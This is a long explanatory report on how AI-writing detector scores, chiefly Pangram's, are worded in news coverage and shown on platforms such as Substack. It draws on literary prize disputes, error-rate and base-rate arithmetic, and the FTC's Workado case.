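A likelihood ratio is easier to picture in terms of how many AI users could fool a review. Suppose 90% of honest writers could pass the review. At a base rate of 1% and the published error rate, passing outweighs the flag only if fewer than about one in 270 AI users could also pass. At the same base rate and a false positive rate of 0.3%, passing outweighs the flag even if one in four AI users could pass.

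Which column matters depends on the decision. A board that would take a prize away only if it were at least 95% sure of AI use can uphold the award without proof that the writer is innocent. Even with the published error rate and a base rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of just over 13 is enough. To reach that ratio, the review would have to pass fewer than about one AI user in 14, which a careful review could plausibly do. A newspaper that wanted to state as a fact that no AI was involved would need much stronger evidence.

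These calculations describe an imaginary population of stories. They give no probability for "The Blue Fighter", because nobody knows which error rate and base rate apply to it. The contents of a particular set of drafts can also be much stronger or weaker evidence than any figure assumed in advance would suggest.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often these reviews are wrong, but a university could run one. It could ask some volunteers to write stories themselves and others to have AI write them, then offer the second group money for faking drafts and file histories that fool an investigator. The share of that group who were cleared would show how much to trust a review that clears a writer, and the share of honest volunteers who weren't cleared would show how much to trust one that doesn't.

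## How journalists have reported detector scores, and how to word one

Most people learn of a detector score from a news report, so they can judge it only if the reporter included enough detail. They need to know which version of the detector produced the score, which label the number refers to and how long the text was. They also need the detector's error rate for that kind of writing, the base rate, the reason someone checked the text, and the writer's reply.

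### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the British literary magazine Granta published online. According to Pangram, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted on May 18 that ChatGPT had generated the story, pointing to its many "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Another user then ran it through Pangram's detector, which rated it 100% AI-generated. Readers therefore suspected the story before anyone scanned it, possibly because of the same stylistic features that the detector picked up.

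The first reports hedged in different places. Allen (2026), in *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*, put the doubt in the headline and wrote of "strong evidence" that AI had generated the entire story. The Literary Hub article also described Pangram as a program that "detects AI writing with 99% accuracy", without attributing the figure to anyone. Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026) changed this to "claims 99% accuracy" and reported that the story "got 100% red flags". The 99% is a claim about the detector's past results, and the 100% is the share of the story that it flagged. Neither is the probability that Nazir used AI, but a reader who sees both numbers in one sentence could easily conclude that there was a 99% chance that AI wrote the whole story.

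Later that week, Vauhini Vara put the score in context in The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026). She had Jenna Russell of Pangram scan the prize's winning stories back to its launch in 2012, and the detector flagged almost none of them. According to the passage Longreads quotes, the exceptions included three of the five winners from 2026. Pangram flagged the stories by Nazir and John Edward DeMicoli "as likely to have been entirely AI-generated", and it flagged 89% of the text in Sharon Aruparayil's. It also flagged 88% of a winning story from 2025, whose author didn't respond to a request for comment.

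The words "of the text" make clear that the percentages are shares, not probabilities. The passage also names the label and discloses that the person who ran the test works for Pangram. It omits the detector's version, the length of the stories and any error rate. The version matters because Pangram announced version 3.3 that same month. UnHerd reported 92% for what was apparently Aruparayil's story. Different detector versions or slightly different copies of the text could explain the gap between 89% and 92%, but readers can't check this without knowing what each outlet scanned.

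The older winners serve as control texts. With five winners a year, about 55 stories date from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT. According to the essay *The Real Scandal Isn’t That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* on the site Unpublished, the detector flagged four stories in total, all from 2025 and 2026. Finding no flags in those 55 stories rules out only false positive rates above about 5% for this kind of fiction. Even at that rate, the detector would rarely flag three of five winners in one year by chance, so the comparison was worth publishing. But it can't show whether a flag comes from AI drafting, AI editing or a writing style that the detector misclassifies.

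Vara writes that unless the results are "fatally flawed", they suggest another explanation for the authors' denials, which is that writers may have found a loophole because AI use is so hard to prove. But a detector can be right about nearly every story and still be wrong about one, and a writer who let a program smooth the sentences might sincerely deny having used AI to write.

Of the three writers, only Aruparayil answered The Atlantic. She said she hadn't used AI at any point "in the writing, editing, or development process" and had time-stamped drafts, but she declined to share them. On June 22 Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had completed a review. The Foundation had questioned all the regional winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and was "satisfied that AI was not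 used to write the winning stories". It ran no detector, because of concerns about consent and ownership, though Farook accepted that detectors can be useful indicators.

The Foundation then named Nazir the overall winner. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he said he had completed six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone with speech-to-text software. A reporter could ask which program he used and whether it tidied his wording, because such edits might lead a detector to flag a story he had composed himself.

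### How claims change in the retelling

The Week's *Pangram* (2026), a digest of other outlets' articles from late October, says that Pangram deemed a Commonwealth winner "to have been entirely authored by AI". It leaves out The Atlantic's qualifier "likely" and doesn't mention that the Foundation had cleared all the winners four months earlier.

Some summaries of The Atlantic's October article on the Caine Prize were less cautious than its headline. The headline was "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI", but Literary Hub introduced the article as "claiming that the winner of The Caine Prize used AI to write his story". A headline can also be less cautious than its own article. The one on Unpublished presupposes that AI wrote a prize-winning story, while the essay beneath it explains that Pangram's flags prove nothing on their own.

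Some outlets erred in the other direction. Gizmodo dismissed the case against Nazir as complaints backed by "extremely fallible AI detectors". That was a fair description of most detectors in 2023, but it doesn't match the rate at which Pangram flagged human writers in independent tests. The headline of ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* adds that "No tool can confirm it". This is true, but a reader might take it to mean that a flag is not evidence.

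Even the Foundation's conclusion changed as others repeated it. Farook wrote that AI was not used "to write" the stories, which leaves open whether AI corrected or polished them. The article that Repeating Islands reproduces says the review concluded that AI had not been used "in the creation of" the stories, which rules out more uses of AI. NPR reported that the review had found the allegations "unfounded". A reporter can avoid changing the meaning by quoting the key phrase.

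Reports of denials also need to match what the person denied. When the investor David Sacks posted on X in September, readers ran the post through Pangram, which rated it entirely AI-generated. According to Ronacher, Sacks replied that such detectors are bogus. He disputed the tool without saying whether he had used AI, so "Sacks denied using AI" would misreport his reply. Aruparayil's denial covers writing, editing and development, so shortening it to "denies that AI wrote her story" would leave out most of what she denied.

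A percentage given without explanation can mislead readers even if nobody rewords it. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) describes an article in the Spanish newspaper El País that said a prize-winning Peruvian novel was, according to Pangram, "99 percent AI-generated". Readers could take this to mean that there was a 1% chance that a person wrote the novel. As a share of the text, it means that the detector labelled nearly every page as AI. That would be far more evidence in an 80,000-word novel than in a 300-word column, so the length belongs next to the percentage.

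### Reports about the detector itself

*America Has a Pangram Problem*, in The Atlantic, gives figures for both kinds of error. The company behind Pangram says the detector wrongly identifies text as AI "about one in every 10,000 times", and its chief executive pointed to a test in which the detector missed about one AI text in 70. Giving both figures is good practice because the two errors affect different people. But readers can't tell from "times" that the first figure applies only to human-written texts.

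The article also says a University of Chicago paper tested about 3,000 texts, most of them at least 500 words long, and found hardly any false positives. If this is the study by Jabarian and Imas, only the 1,992 human-written texts could have produced a false positive. The Amazon reviews among them averaged 80 words.

The Atlantic warns that AI accusations could turn into a witch hunt, which is a worry about false positives. But the experiment it describes tested for missed AI text. The reporter had ChatGPT and Claude write short articles, then ran them through a humanizer called Walter Writes AI. Pangram labeled all of them human. This is a good reason to distrust a "human" verdict, but it doesn't show that innocent writers get flagged.

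A critical report should therefore state which error it found and in what kind of text. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, did this when it tested Pangram. It noticed that Pangram tended to miss AI text that rhymed or repeated itself, built 588 samples to exploit this, and got 86% of them past the detector. A headline such as "Pangram wrong 86% of the time" would be misleading, because Indicator designed those samples to fool it. Indicator was still "relatively impressed" with Pangram. It also shared all 2,154 of its test samples with paying members, who can check what the detector got wrong.

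Reports on people who use detectors can treat the flags as settled facts. In *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, a short item for Semafor, Ruberry (2026) describes amateur investigators on a "crusade" against AI writing. Ruberry writes that Pangram has been credited with "unmasking AI use" at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and with helping to end a lucrative book deal. The item links to WIRED for the book deal. The word "unmasking" implies that someone confirmed the AI use.

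Kate Gilgan, who wrote a "Modern Love" column for the Times, told Vara that she had used at least five AI products for "inspiration and guidance and correction". "AI use" accurately describes her column, but "AI-written" does not. James Taranto, an editor at the Journal, disputed the evidence after Pangram's website gave different results from the newspaper study for the same opinion pieces. A reporter could cover both cases by writing that Pangram flagged articles in the two papers, that one author acknowledged using AI, and that an editor at the other paper contested the results.

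### One statistic in four wordings

Pangram's most quoted error rate is the 0.0041% from its own test of version 4 on English web texts. Four versions of this figure are in circulation or could be:

| Wording | What a reader may believe | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| "Only one mistake per 24,000 documents" | The detector makes one error of any kind in 24,000 texts | If half the texts are AI-generated, it makes about 41 errors |
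| "1 out of 24,000 cases" | Only one accused writer in 24,000 is innocent | If one text in 1,000 is AI-generated, about one flag in 25 is wrong |
| "0.0041% false AI accusations" | 0.0041% of accusations are false | The same as in the row above |
| "About 1 in 24,000 human-written texts in the company's own test" | The detector rarely flags a human text of the kind tested | Correct |

The first wording is from the headline in The Decoder, which does attribute the figure to Pangram. The article beneath it correctly explains that the rate applies to human writing and that the detector catches 99.66% of AI text. The headline leaves out the 0.34% of AI text that the detector misses. In a collection of 12,000 human and 12,000 AI texts, those misses would be nearly all of the detector's mistakes, with about 41 AI texts missed and an average of about 0.5 human texts wrongly flagged.

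The Week gave Pangram's claimed error rate as "just 1 out of 24,000 cases", shortly before asking whether to trust the author or the detector. In that context, "cases" sounds like accusations, so a reader would naturally conclude that Kundizeza, the Caine Prize winner, had one chance in 24,000 of being innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again.

Ronacher reports "0.0041% false AI accusations and 0.34% missed AI text", which separates the two errors, and he attributes the figures to the company. But a percentage of "accusations" should mean a share of the texts flagged as AI, and this figure is the share of human-written texts that were wrongly flagged. Writing "0.0041% of human-written texts" would fix this.

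The fourth wording specifies which texts the rate covers and who measured it. In an article about a short story, it still needs a warning that the test used web texts. "Accuracy" is worse than any error rate because it depends on the mix of texts in the test. Tom's Guide's *I tested dozens of AI detectors* reported accuracy, but it at least put "claims 99% accuracy" in its headline and noted in the article that the figure is Pangram's own.

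### Images and audio

Detectors for images and sound can make the same two errors, and in news reporting a false positive can discredit real evidence. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Israeli government published a photograph of a baby's burned body. A free detector called AI or Not labelled it AI-generated, and people on social media used the result to dismiss the photograph as propaganda. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined it for the news site 404 Media and found no sign that AI had made it. The detector has changed since then, so the case is weak evidence of its current error rate.

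A September 2026 report in Jewish World Review did much better with a disputed audio clip, which appeared to record a man named Moss talking about his campaign. Farid said the clip didn't sound spliced and that its metadata suggested an iPhone recording. Another investigator, Henk van Ess, said that the commercial detector Hive had not flagged it, and that the voice technology company ElevenLabs had said the clip wasn't made with its tool. The report also said that nobody knew where the clip came from, that neither expert could authenticate it, and that neither had biometrically compared the voice with Moss's. It noted that a spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Moss denied particular statements.

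In that report, "not flagged" was one piece of evidence among several. Saying that a detector had found the recording genuine would have been the same mistake as saying that a detector had proved a story was written by AI.

### Whether to publish a score

Journalists can use a score without publishing it. *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism* (Mintz, 2026), a Nieman Lab article, describes how the editor of a small nonprofit news outlet uses Pangram to scan job applicants' cover letters, freelance pitches, town government statements and emails from the community. He usually does so because he has a hunch or has noticed a familiar sign of AI writing, and he often takes no action and tells nobody. If a pitch is flagged, he might ask whether the freelancer could deliver the story without AI. Asking, rather than quietly rejecting the pitch, gives a wrongly flagged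 freelancer a chance to show what they can do.

The case for publishing is that undisclosed AI use can matter to people who have no other way to discover it. Readers of a newspaper column may want to know whose words they are reading, and entrants who lost to a prizewinner have a stake in whether the rules were followed. Publication can also push institutions to act. The Times introduced guidance banning freelancers from using AI as Gilgan had. According to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026), the Foundation upheld its 2026 decision but delayed opening the next prize until January to strengthen its safeguards.

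Readers can also check a published score, especially if the report links to the result, and see the version, labels and passages behind the percentage. This is an advantage over an anonymous expert's opinion. But if a hundred readers run the same version on the same text and all get "100% AI", their results together count as only one piece of evidence.

Once published, an accusation is hard to take back. Kundizeza says some people still doubt him, although the Caine Prize cleared him. Hedging offers limited protection. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) describes an Atlantic article whose headline suggested that *Daggermouth* "could be the first best-selling novel partly written by a chatbot". Even with "could be" and "partly", the headline attaches suspicion to a named book. The article drew on a study that combined Pangram with a search for rare expressions, so the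 score was not the only evidence. H.M. Wolfe, who wrote the novel, denies the allegation.

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that earlier Commonwealth-winning stories were run through Pangram without their authors' permission. This objection is weaker for published stories than for private manuscripts, though even a published author may not want their work tested. He also argues, citing Stanford research, that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. NPR points out that the Stanford study dates from 2023, before Pangram was available. Kejera is also concerned about whose work gets checked. That concern doesn't depend on the Stanford study, because a journalist who scans only the winners of certain prizes can find flags only among those winners.

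The available advice is fairly consistent. Indicator recommends using a detector's result as one element of a broader investigation. The Authors Guild, the main professional organisation for published writers in the United States, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's result alone, according to NPR. In a note to readers quoted by LBC, Granta described "speculation" that some stories "may have been at least partially AI-generated" and kept them online until definite evidence emerged. A reporter can follow this advice by treating a flag as a reason to ask questions. Publishing the score is reasonable once there is other evidence, the writer has had time to reply and the public has a clear interest in the answer. A score alone is rarely enough reason to name an unknown person who wrote a blog post.

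### Rewriting a poor report

Here is an invented headline and paragraph that repeat the mistakes above:

> **AI wrote prize-winning story, detector proves**
>
> The story that won this year's Harbour Prize was written by AI. Pangram, which is wrong in just one out of 24,000 cases, found that it was 96% AI. The author denies the claim.

With the facts a reporter should have collected, it could become:

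> **Harbour Prize examines winner's drafts after AI detector flags story**
>
> The Harbour Prize is examining drafts of this year's winning story after a reader who found its style suspicious ran it through an AI detector. The author says she wrote and edited the story without AI. Pangram 4.1 labelled 96% of the 3,200-word text AI-generated and the rest human. The label does not show whether AI drafted the story or reworded it. In Pangram's own test, version 4 wrongly flagged about 1 in 24,000 human-written web texts, but its error rate on prize-winning fiction is uncertain. The share of such flags that are wrong could be below 1 in 100 or nearly 1 in 4, depending on that rate and on how common AI writing is among prizewinners. The detector labelled all 20 earlier winning stories human. The author has given her drafts to the prize, which expects to announce its findings in January.

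The new headline reports the flag and the review but leaves open who wrote the story. The author's denial moves up to the first paragraph, which now specifies what she denies. "Labelled 96% of the 3,200-word text" replaces "96% AI", so readers know that the number is a share of the whole story.

The range covers both earlier estimates of how often a flag on a prize story is wrong, which were about 0.3% on a defender's assumptions and about 23% on a critic's. A reporter without room for the range can write that nobody knows how often the detector is wrong about such stories. The 20 earlier winners are a useful comparison, but they rule out only error rates above about 14%, so the report shouldn't present them as proof.

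For a news brief, one sentence can be enough: "The AI detector Pangram 4.1 labelled most of the story AI-generated; the author denies using AI, and the prize's organisers are examining her drafts."

Before publishing a score, a reporter can check that the article answers these questions:

- Which detector and version produced the score, on what date, and can readers see the result?
- Is the number a share of the text, a probability or something else, and which labels does it include?
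- How many words did the detector check, and were they the whole text or an excerpt?
- How often does it flag human writing of this kind, and who measured that?
- How common is AI writing likely to be among comparable texts?
- Who chose this text, why, and what else did they scan?
- What exactly does the writer admit or deny, and what do drafts or other records show?
- If a review later clears the writer or confirms the AI use, who will update the article?

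## How platforms and detector companies present scores

Journalists can explain a detector score before readers see it, but people who run a detector themselves or follow a link to someone else's result depend on what the company chose to display.

### Substack's scan button

On July 21, 2026, the newsletter platform Substack gave readers a button that runs Pangram on the text they are reading. The button works on posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words published on or after that day, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. Only the person who requests a scan sees the result. The result gives Pangram's estimate of how much of the text is human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, according to the newsletter Late to the Future.

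Substack uses the word "Claudefishing" for cases where readers admire a post for its human voice and then learn that a bot wrote it. Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, says he objects to the deception, not to AI itself: "But when I want Claude's opinion, I'll ask Claude." In *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the AI detection scans are meant to give readers more context and don't affect which posts the platform recommends.

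The headline of Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) suggests that Substack also has a commercial motive. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) traces the partnership to Jasmine Sun, a journalist and former Substack employee who kept urging the company to work with Pangram. She introduced Best to Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, in June, and the feature went live within about two months.

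Substack writers can scan their drafts before publishing, report a scan they think is wrong, and add a "How I make this" statement about their process. Scanning a draft lets an honest writer discover a false positive before publishing. It also lets someone who used AI keep revising until the flag disappears, which is why researcher Mor Naaman calls detection a losing battle. A "human" result on Substack is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on a text whose author never tested it.

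Writers can also switch detection off, and readers then see the notice "AI detection unavailable". The newsletter writer haverin switched it off in protest, and objects in *This is the Line* that he has to do so for every post. Another newsletter, Tech Trenches, calls the notice "its own kind of verdict". The notice would be evidence of AI use only if people who use AI switch detection off more often than others do. They may, but haverin says openly that he uses AI, so he had little to hide by switching it off.

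Many writers disliked the feature. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, told her followers that detectors are "notoriously, wildly inaccurate" and that one false accusation can ruin a reputation. Her claim about accuracy is out of date for Pangram, but her point about reputations doesn't depend on the error rate. Mack Collier, who uses AI to write his newsletter, refused to apologise for it. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, objected to the score but liked the "How I make this" statement, where writers can explain how they used AI, which a score can't show. Late to the Future, whose writer uses AI, declined to call the detector broken.

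Tech Trenches objects more specifically to Spero's comparison of Pangram to an airport scanner. An airport scanner alerts an operator, who opens the bag before anything happens to the traveller, whereas on Substack the score goes straight to a reader who may know nothing about error rates. A writer can report a mistaken scan, but the reader may already have cancelled their subscription.

### Two meeting transcripts

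Karo Zieminski, a newsletter writer, spent the feature's first month testing Pangram on 159,002 words. About 39,000 were Zieminski's own writing and speech, and the rest came from AI. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?* (2026), Zieminski reports that Pangram rated two excerpts from meeting transcripts, of 65 and 52 words, 100% AI-generated. Substack's button doesn't work on texts under 100 words, but Zieminski also used Pangram directly.

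If a detector flags an excerpt this short, the score will usually show as 100%, because the detector often gives the whole text a single label. That label is also more likely to be wrong than one on a longer text.

Even so, chance is a poor explanation for two such errors. If Zieminski had cut all 38,911 words of writing and speech into pieces of this length, there would have been about 670 pieces. Pangram reports a false positive rate of about 0.02% for version 4 on texts of 50 to 99 words. At that rate, the expected number of false flags among the 670 pieces is 0.13, and the chance of two or more is below 1%.

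Polished technical speech may be harder for Pangram than the texts that the 0.02% figure is based on. The transcripts may also differ from what Zieminski said, because some meeting software uses a language model to tidy its transcripts. Some of the scans may have used version 3.3, which Pangram replaced a week into the experiment. Transcribing the recordings word for word and scanning them again would help distinguish between these explanations. Zieminski describes the work as a study of one author, not a benchmark.

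deBoer argues that if 50 words are too few for a reliable result, Pangram shouldn't accept 50 words. The company has gone in the opposite direction. When it released version 3.2, Pangram lowered its minimum from 75 words to 50 and said it had worked on short posts because people were using its bot on X to check tweets. GPTZero was more cautious when it scanned Substack newsletters for an investigation of its own. It skipped posts under 300 words because its accuracy tends to drop on short ones.

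There is little independent evidence on short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on 200 Amazon reviews averaging 80 words, and it wrongly flagged one. One error in 200 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the result can't show whether Substack's 100-word minimum is high enough.

### Labels and links that travel

AI Directory reports that Pangram's Chrome extension can automatically label posts as likely AI-written while people scroll through Reddit, X, LinkedIn, Medium and Substack. Automatic checking avoids the bias that arises when people scan only the writing they already suspect.

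Suppose someone scrolls past 200 short posts a day, 40 of them AI-generated. That share is close to the 21.9% of Substack posts that Pangram flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted in its own July 2026 study, as Tech Trenches reports. At Pangram's published rates for texts of 50 to 99 words, the extension would correctly label about 14,400 AI posts over a year and wrongly label about 12 human posts as AI, which is about one wrong label in 1,200.

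The errors could be worse for the writers of those 12 posts than a single mistaken scan, because everyone who uses the extension would normally see the same false label.

Pangram also gives each result its own web page, which users can share. Ronacher recalls that people checked David Sacks's post on X "within a few minutes", and a link to the result soon circulated. On one such page, Pangram states that 85% of a text "is likely AI-generated" and highlights the passages. The page's link preview description omits the word "likely", so people who don't open the link may see only the stronger wording.

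Below the result, the page gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, "sometimes a bit higher, or a bit lower" for different kinds of writing. This understates the variation, since Pangram measured a rate 49 times as high when it tested version 3.3 on human poems. The page also doesn't show who chose the text, how many other texts they scanned, or whether they cut it from something longer.

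A link is still better than a screenshot, which anyone can crop or edit. Whitcomb reproduces an exchange from October 2026 in which Spero publicly asked an X user why they had "photoshopped the results page". The question doesn't prove that the user altered anything, but a link to the original result would have let everyone compare it with the screenshot.

### Choosing what to display

Unlike a simple verdict, a percentage can distinguish a long essay with one AI-generated paragraph from an essay that is AI-generated throughout. Its main disadvantage is that it looks like a probability. deBoer writes that many people take "100% AI" to mean "100% confidence". After a month of testing, Zieminski made a similar mistake in an image caption, calling the transcripts' results a "100% AI probability score".

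Showing a confidence level next to the percentage should help, but the two together can be confusing. When the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, scanned a short ChatGPT answer with Pangram, the result was "100% AI generated" with low confidence. This means Pangram labelled the whole text AI, but the evidence for that label was weak. Someone who posted only the percentage would give the impression that the evidence was strong.

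A range could show how coarse the measurement is. For deBoer's 310-word test passage, which was 23% AI-written, "10–40%" would have been more informative than the 100% that Pangram reported. But a range is useful only if the company has tested it on documents of known composition. If the company reports 90% ranges, the true share should fall inside the range for about nine in ten of those documents. When a text is so short that it can receive only one label, the range might have to run from 0% to 100%, and showing no percentage would be clearer.

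A label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI" avoids false precision and is easy to quote, but "mixed" is ambiguous. Epoch AI explains that the detectors use it for documents they classify as part human and part AI, but a reader could easily think it means the result was inconclusive. Labels also don't show how a company weighed false positives against false negatives. Pangram states in its version 3.1 documentation that it tuned the detector to make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative. That is reasonable when a flag could harm a writer, but users should know about it.

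A detector can also return no verdict when the evidence is weak. The table shows how this would work for the invented detector from the start of the report, which scored 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts.

| Rule for the display | Human texts labelled AI | AI texts labelled human | Texts with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" from a score of 50%, otherwise "human" | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| "AI" from a score of 95%, otherwise "human" | 1 | 150 | 0 |
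| "AI" from 95%, "human" below 50%, no verdict in between | 1 | 20 | 179 |

When the detector gives no verdict on middle scores, it makes 21 mistakes, compared with 70 or 151 when it has to classify every text. However, 9% of texts then get no verdict, and users may treat a missing verdict as evidence that the writer used AI. Half the texts in this collection are AI-generated, and among those without a verdict the share is 73%. If only one text in ten were AI-generated, that share would be 23%.

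ProudlyHuman, an organisation that certifies work as human-made, combines the results of several detectors and refuses a certificate if the estimated probability of AI is too high. Its founder, Alan Finkel, told the Reuters Institute that applicants who fail hear only that "we could not confirm that it was human-written". With this wording, ProudlyHuman avoids accusing applicants and allows that it may be wrong. A person reviews the less clear cases, and applicants can appeal.

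GPTZero has tried labelling authors instead of texts. It scanned the latest 25 to 30 posts from each writer in a group on Substack and gave a "Certified Human" badge to writers who had at least 90% of their posts rated human. One false positive alone can't disqualify a writer. But a writer who uses AI to produce one post in 15 can also qualify, so the badge doesn't guarantee that a human wrote any particular post.

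Any of these displays can include a link to error rates, which takes almost no work to add. The link is most useful when it leads to the rates for the detector version and kind of text being checked. The company could also show what share of its flags would be wrong at a few different base rates. For a short note, a cautious label with the option of "no verdict" seems the best choice. For a long document, the share of the text that was flagged and the highlighted passages are also worth showing.

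### How readers interpret a score

Research on medical testing suggests that people often find counts easier to reason about than percentages, so "about 41 of 1,000,000 human-written web texts" is likely to be clearer than "a false positive rate of 0.0041%". The count also shows which texts the rate covers, so readers would be less likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which the moderator in *Scanning for Pangram errors* committed.

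In an experiment described by Tech Trenches, Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 people in the United States. Participants were more likely to think that international students had used AI, especially when the writing had features that people associate with machines. Those who attributed an application to AI also rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability, morality and future success.

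The participants saw no detector score, so the experiment doesn't show how people interpret one. They also formed their own suspicions, and some may have suspected AI because they already thought the application was poor. Researchers could test interpretation directly by showing people the same result as a percentage, a range or a label, and asking how likely it is that AI wrote the text. If the people who saw "85%" mostly answered "85%", the display would be misleading.

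### What "99.9% accurate" refers to

Companies' advertisements have the same problem as their result pages, since a number can be correct and still leave readers with the wrong idea. Several figures for Pangram are in circulation:

| Claim | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "99.9%+ accuracy" | Correct verdicts on human and AI texts together, on the usual meaning of accuracy; the badge on the home page names no test |
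| "99.98% accuracy" | Apparently the same measure, as quoted by the Reuters Institute |
| 99.7% | The share of AI-generated samples from 26 models that version 4 caught |
| About 1 in 10,000 | The share of human texts wrongly flagged, averaged over many kinds of writing; Pangram was already using this figure in 2025 |
| About 1 in 24,000 | The share of human-written English web texts that version 4 wrongly flagged |

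The 99.7% is a sensitivity, although Pangram's *AI Detector* page uses the word "accuracy" for the results on individual models, such as 99.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.4% for Grok 4.3. A program that labelled every text "AI" would score 100% on each of these tests.

The 99.9% is harder to pin down because accuracy depends on the mix of texts. Version 4's accuracy works out to 99.88% on the samples eesel lists for it, about two-thirds of which are human-written. The badge may refer to another test, but with these error rates, version 4 could reach 99.98% only if fewer than about 5% of the texts were AI-generated.

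The next table shows how the mix of human and AI texts changes the result for version 4 and for an imaginary detector with the two error rates swapped. The imaginary detector wrongly flags 0.34% of human texts and misses 0.0041% of AI texts.

| Share of AI texts in the test | Accuracy of Pangram 4 | Accuracy of the imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.996% | 99.66% |
| 5% | 99.98% | 99.68% |
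| 30% | 99.90% | 99.76% |
| 50% | 99.83% | 99.83% |
| 100% | 99.66% | 99.996% |

On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the two detectors are equally accurate, but the imaginary one wrongly flags about 83 times as many human writers as the other. A university that compared only their accuracy could choose the wrong one.

eesel also lists a measure called AUROC, which Pangram gives as 0.9916 for version 4. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and it doesn't depend on the mix. But it covers all possible thresholds at once, so it can't tell a writer how often the detector would wrongly flag work like theirs at the threshold actually in use.

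### The Workado case

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a complaint against the detector company Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, and a proposed settlement. Workado had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, but according to the complaint, independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

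The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, although Workado had told customers that it used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a broader claim of over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rate measured on one kind of text couldn't support that claim, because a detector could in principle reach 98% on academic papers and still do little better than guessing on blog posts.

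The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC says the order requires Workado to stop advertising its detectors' accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order also doesn't show that other companies' claims are false, and Pangram has published far more evidence than Workado apparently had.

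The 53% accuracy figure needs the same scrutiny as the 98% figure, because detectors with very different error rates can score 53%. If half the test texts were AI-generated, a detector could score 53% by flagging 10% of AI texts and 4% of human ones, or by flagging 96% of AI texts and 90% of human ones. Both detectors would be nearly useless, but the second would also flag the work of most honest writers.
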